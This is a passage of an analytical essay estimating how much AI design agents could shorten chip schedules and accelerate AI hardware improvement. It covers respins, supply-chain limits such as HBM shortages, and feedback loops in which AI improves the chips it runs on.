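Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits when customers worry about failed chips. But its chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, writes that the data do not support a simple explanation for these failures, such as a shortage of engineers. Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, but respondents also name firmware, power, clocking and security. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct, coverage is complete and the software starts in emulation. Agents that work on one block at a time would miss such faults.

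AI companies that design their own chips may have more trouble than most. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in the 2024 survey was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design them, including large cloud companies.

A respin repeats the wait for the factory, after engineers have found and corrected the fault. If that wait is six months each time and 95% of projects need at least one respin, the average project loses at least

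0.95 × 6 = 5.7 months

The loss is smaller when a correction affects only the wiring, because the factory can keep half-finished wafers in reserve and add the corrected wiring to them. Agents that raised first-silicon success to 50% would cut the minimum average loss to 3 months, even if they made no design step faster.

### The speed-up in calendar time

Amdahl's law limits how much agents can shorten a chip's schedule, just as it limits how much labour they can save. If a chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and produce in volume, agents shorten only the 24 months of design.

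| Design speed | Design (months) | Everything after (months) | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 24 | 12 | 36 | 1 |
| 2.8 times faster | 8.6 | 12 | 20.6 | 1.75 |
| 5 times faster | 4.8 | 12 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| Instant | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

The second row uses the rough estimate that a team of 100 designers can do the work of 280. This is generous, because the estimate is of labour hours, not calendar time.

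Making design five times faster cuts it from 24 months to 4.8, saving 19.2 months. Eliminating the remaining 4.8 months would save only a quarter as much and would require infinitely fast agents. If the project also needs one six-month respin, designing five times faster cuts the total from 42 months to 22.8, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With two years after tape-out, as for Jalapeño, the speed-up would be 1.7 times, and instant design would raise it to at most 2.

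Once design takes 4.8 months, a six-month respin takes longer than the whole design, so more testing before tape-out becomes more worthwhile. An extra month of testing saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a respin by more than about 17 percentage points.

### Verkor's three to six months

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams of 100 or more will be able to tape out the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. That would make design six times faster at both ends of the range. If everything after tape-out still takes 12 months, the shortest projects would go from 30 months to 15 and the longest from 48 to 18, making the whole process 2 to 2.7 times faster.

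Making design six times faster would be hard if people's share of the work took as long as before. Suppose people spend two months of an 18-month project choosing the architecture and reviewing results. To reach tape-out in three months, agents would have to fit the other 16 months of work into one. They could do much of it in parallel, but a late change to the RTL would still have to go through synthesis, layout and timing analysis one after another. If one full pass takes a week, only four fit in the month.

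Verkor's evidence for large designs is thin. The company tested its system on the code of an out-of-order processor with a 13-stage pipeline, and reports that the system resolved functional and timing problems as well as it had on the small VerCore. The paper gives no times or success rates for this test. Finding faults in an existing processor also requires fewer decisions than designing a new one.

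The best comparison is Jalapeño, which took nine months from first RTL to tape-out, after earlier work on the architecture. Six months might therefore be realistic for a new version of an existing chip, where the team can reuse most of the code and tests. Designing a new leading chip in three months, counted from the first ideas, would be much faster than anything a company has demonstrated.

### How fast AI chips already improve

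Agents would add to a trend that is already steep. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The estimate covers the chips that companies actually bought, adjusted for inflation. (The first and last quarters alone imply about 40% a year, so the exact rate depends on how one fits the curve.)

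The speed and energy efficiency of AI chips have risen at similar rates. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grows by 36% a year (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*), and shorter number formats and circuits built for multiplying matrices have added further gains. The leading chips do 40% more work per watt each year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*).

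Rahman names both better manufacturing and specialised design as causes but does not say how much each contributed. Bill Dally of Nvidia gave a breakdown in a 2023 talk. Over about ten years, the speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models had risen a thousandfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 |
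| Manufacturing process | 2.5 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 |

The manufacturing process accounts for only 13% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the shares of factors that multiply add up. The rest came from number formats and architecture, which agents can work on. These are one company's figures for peak speed, which real programs rarely reach.

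The two largest sources of improvement, shorter numbers and larger instructions, may not last. The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the length of its numbers, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller. The newest chips already use 4 bits, which leaves little to remove. Larger instructions helped by spreading the energy used to fetch and decode each one over more arithmetic. Once that energy is a small share of the total, reducing it further saves little. Agents may therefore have to find new kinds of improvement just to keep the trend going.

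Companies also make each chip faster by putting more silicon into it. Huawei plans a fourfold gain from its Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the new manufacturing process to make transistors only 20% denser, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come mostly from larger pieces of silicon or more pieces per package. This raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar, because the customer also pays for the extra silicon.

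If agents found an extra 10% every year, annual growth in performance per dollar would rise from 49% to 64%. That would be just within Epoch AI's current range of uncertainty.

### Newer designs, more often

A chip that takes three years from first ideas to volume production has to suit AI models that don't exist when its architects start work. The computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it grows 125-fold in 36 months and about 9.5-fold in 16.8 months. With faster design, architects would have to guess much less about what their chips will run.

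Faster design would not necessarily lead to more frequent releases. A company can already release a chip every year, even if each takes three years, by having several teams work on successive generations at once. With agents, it could keep that schedule with fewer teams or release chips more often.

More frequent releases are worth less than one might expect. With a new chip every two years, the newest one on sale is on average a year old, and with a new chip every year it is six months old. If the underlying technology improves by 49% a year, buyers get chips that are on average

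1.49^0.5 = 1.22

times as good for the same money. They gain this 22% only once, and after that chips improve at the old rate. The rate itself rises only if each generation teaches designers something that they use in the next, or if agents find improvements that people would have missed.

Manufacturing and memory also have their own schedules. TSMC aims to have its 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028 and its 1.4 nm-class process by 2029. A company that designs a new chip every six months would have to make several chips on the same process.

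### More kinds of chip

Cheaper design matters most for chips that sell in small numbers. If a chip costs $400 million to design and its masks cost $30 million, a company that makes 100,000 of them has to recover $4,300 on each. If agents cut the design cost to a fifth, that falls to $1,100. For a chip that sells six million units, the same cut saves only about $50 per chip, compared with the roughly $40,000 that Nvidia's B300 costs.

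If a specialised chip saves its owner $2,000 compared with a general one, the owner would need 215,000 of them to cover design and mask costs without agents, and 55,000 with agents. Krishna and colleagues expect companies to find many uses for chips that sell too few units to be profitable today. Specialised chips also need their own software, and they lose their value if AI models change in ways the chips' designers did not foresee.

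A memory shortage can be another reason to specialise. Huawei combines the same Ascend 950 compute die with two kinds of memory. The version for reading prompts uses slower memory that is easier to get, while the version for generating answers uses fast memory. Epoch AI attributes this choice to a shortage of fast memory.

### What limits the number of chips

Once a design is ready, the number of chips made depends on the supply chain. Agents could give every company an excellent design without increasing wafer production.

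Huawei is the best example of a company held back by a shortage of parts and advanced manufacturing rather than of designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker. Its output would do the work of 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, while Nvidia's would do the work of 23 million, about 25 times as much.

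The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Most of Huawei's production in 2026 relies on older stocks, smuggled parts or slower kinds of memory. Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, and split the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
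|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

Better chip design could reduce only the second factor. Even if agents eliminated it in 2026, Nvidia would still produce 73 times as much computing power. They could not eliminate all of it, because part of it comes from manufacturing. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chip fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as the best process Huawei can use. Design would matter more by 2028, as Chinese memory production grows.

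Memory factories take years to expand. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 in 2028. Even Nvidia, which gets more HBM than any other company, is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply.

The Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows that plentiful electricity cannot make up for too few and weaker chips. China has abundant energy, and satellite images show dense cooling equipment on the buildings that house AI chips. Yet Cottier and Bye estimate that the site has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

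Packaging can also limit production. Between 2026 and 2028, TSMC plans to increase its largest packages from 5.5 to 14 times the area that a chipmaking machine can expose at once. A package with more parts can fail in more ways, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory.

Design can still stretch a limited supply. Huawei reduced the size of each compute die from about 665 square millimetres in its previous chip to about 400, probably to lose fewer of them to defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

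yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

At an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14% of the larger dies and 30% of the smaller ones would have no defects, so using the smaller dies would yield about twice as much flawless silicon from the same wafers. Real chips can tolerate some defects, however, by switching off faulty parts. Agents could look for more design choices like this, or for circuits that need less memory. Where electricity limits a data centre, chips that use 10% less power for the same work would let it do 11% more.

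Such savings are small compared with what the industry already gains by spending more. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, the remaining factor is

2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68

so buyers spend about 68% more each year. That cannot continue for long without large changes in the economy. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI points out that producing computing power much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

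### When AI improves the chips it runs on

Better chips can run more or better AI, which can then help design the next chips. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" of this kind, but much of it is financial and would work even if people designed every chip. OpenAI says better infrastructure leads to better models, which bring in more customers and revenue, which pay for more infrastructure.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods for AI and runs them on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the chips, partly by doing the kind of manufacturing research that companies such as TSMC do. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. Agents that design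 chips are only part of the chip-technology loop.

The software loop has the shortest delay, because a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has tested it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, which range from about a threefold to a fourfold improvement a year. At the threefold rate, software would become 4.7 times as efficient in the 16.8 months that a chip would take if design were five times faster. In another Forethought paper from 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that a software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, without better chips.

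The chip-technology loop takes much longer to complete. Overlapping teams can't shorten it, because the AI that designs the next chip can't benefit from the last one until that chip has been manufactured. Suppose that in each cycle, agents make chips 10% better than they would otherwise have been. A 36-month cycle would then add 3.2% a year, and a 16.8-month cycle would add 7%. If agents with 10% more computing power then found 10% larger improvements, the next cycle's gain would be 11%. This feedback would be real, but for years it would be hard to notice beside the 49% trend.

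Davidson and colleagues accept that the two chip loops have longer delays, but argue that they could keep AI progress accelerating after the software loop has run out of improvements. New chips also spread quickly. If sales of computing power grow 2.5 times a year, the chips sold in the last 12 months make up

1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

of all the computing power ever sold.

History gives some support to the idea that chip research improves chips enough to sustain a loop in which better chips allow more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over those roughly four decades, the number of researchers doubled about four times and density about 21 times, so each doubling of research brought roughly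 five doublings of density. If AI did all the research, and twice the computing power meant twice the research, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of research brought more than one doubling of density.

That calculation leaves out the experiments in real factories and the increasingly expensive machines needed to improve manufacturing, which produced most of the gains in density. An AI can analyse a test wafer faster than a person can, but the wafer still spends months in the factory. Better simulations could replace some experiments, though someone has to check the simulations against real wafers.

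Computing power also isn't the main limit on chip design today. At Verkor, the bottleneck is human review, which better chips would not speed up. Redwood's 48-hour cycle would speed up the loop only a little, because it ends long before a factory has made anything. The loop would become much stronger if agents could also do the review.

### Signs that the loop is speeding up

A record time to tape-out would be weak evidence that AI hardware is advancing faster, because it leaves out manufacturing and depends on when a company starts counting. The evidence would be stronger if several companies cut the time from first architecture work to volume production, and did so again with their next chips.

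First-silicon success should also rise if agents improve verification. Siemens has run its survey every two years, and a 2028 edition that recruited respondents the same way would allow a fair comparison. The 5% in 2026 is weak evidence for or against agents, because many of the chips in that survey must have been designed before companies had them.

Performance per dollar would have to grow faster than 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's present range, for several years to suggest that faster design was speeding up AI hardware. Even then, the growth could have come from Nvidia cutting its prices in response to competition. Growth in the total computing power sold would be weaker evidence, because companies can achieve it by spending more. Manufacturers' claims about single chips can also mislead. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt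 of its predecessor. Over the roughly two years between them, that is growth of about 130% a year, far above the usual 40%, but the claim does not separate the contribution of agents from those of memory, manufacturing and human designers.

The most direct test would be to give agents different amounts of computing power for the same design task, with the same manufacturing process and memory. If ten times the computing power produced a chip only 1% better, the feedback loop would be weak however quickly the agents worked. A 30% improvement, repeated in the next generation, would mean that each generation of chips was substantially helping to improve the next. Chip companies could run this test on single blocks of a chip today, without waiting for anything to be manufactured.
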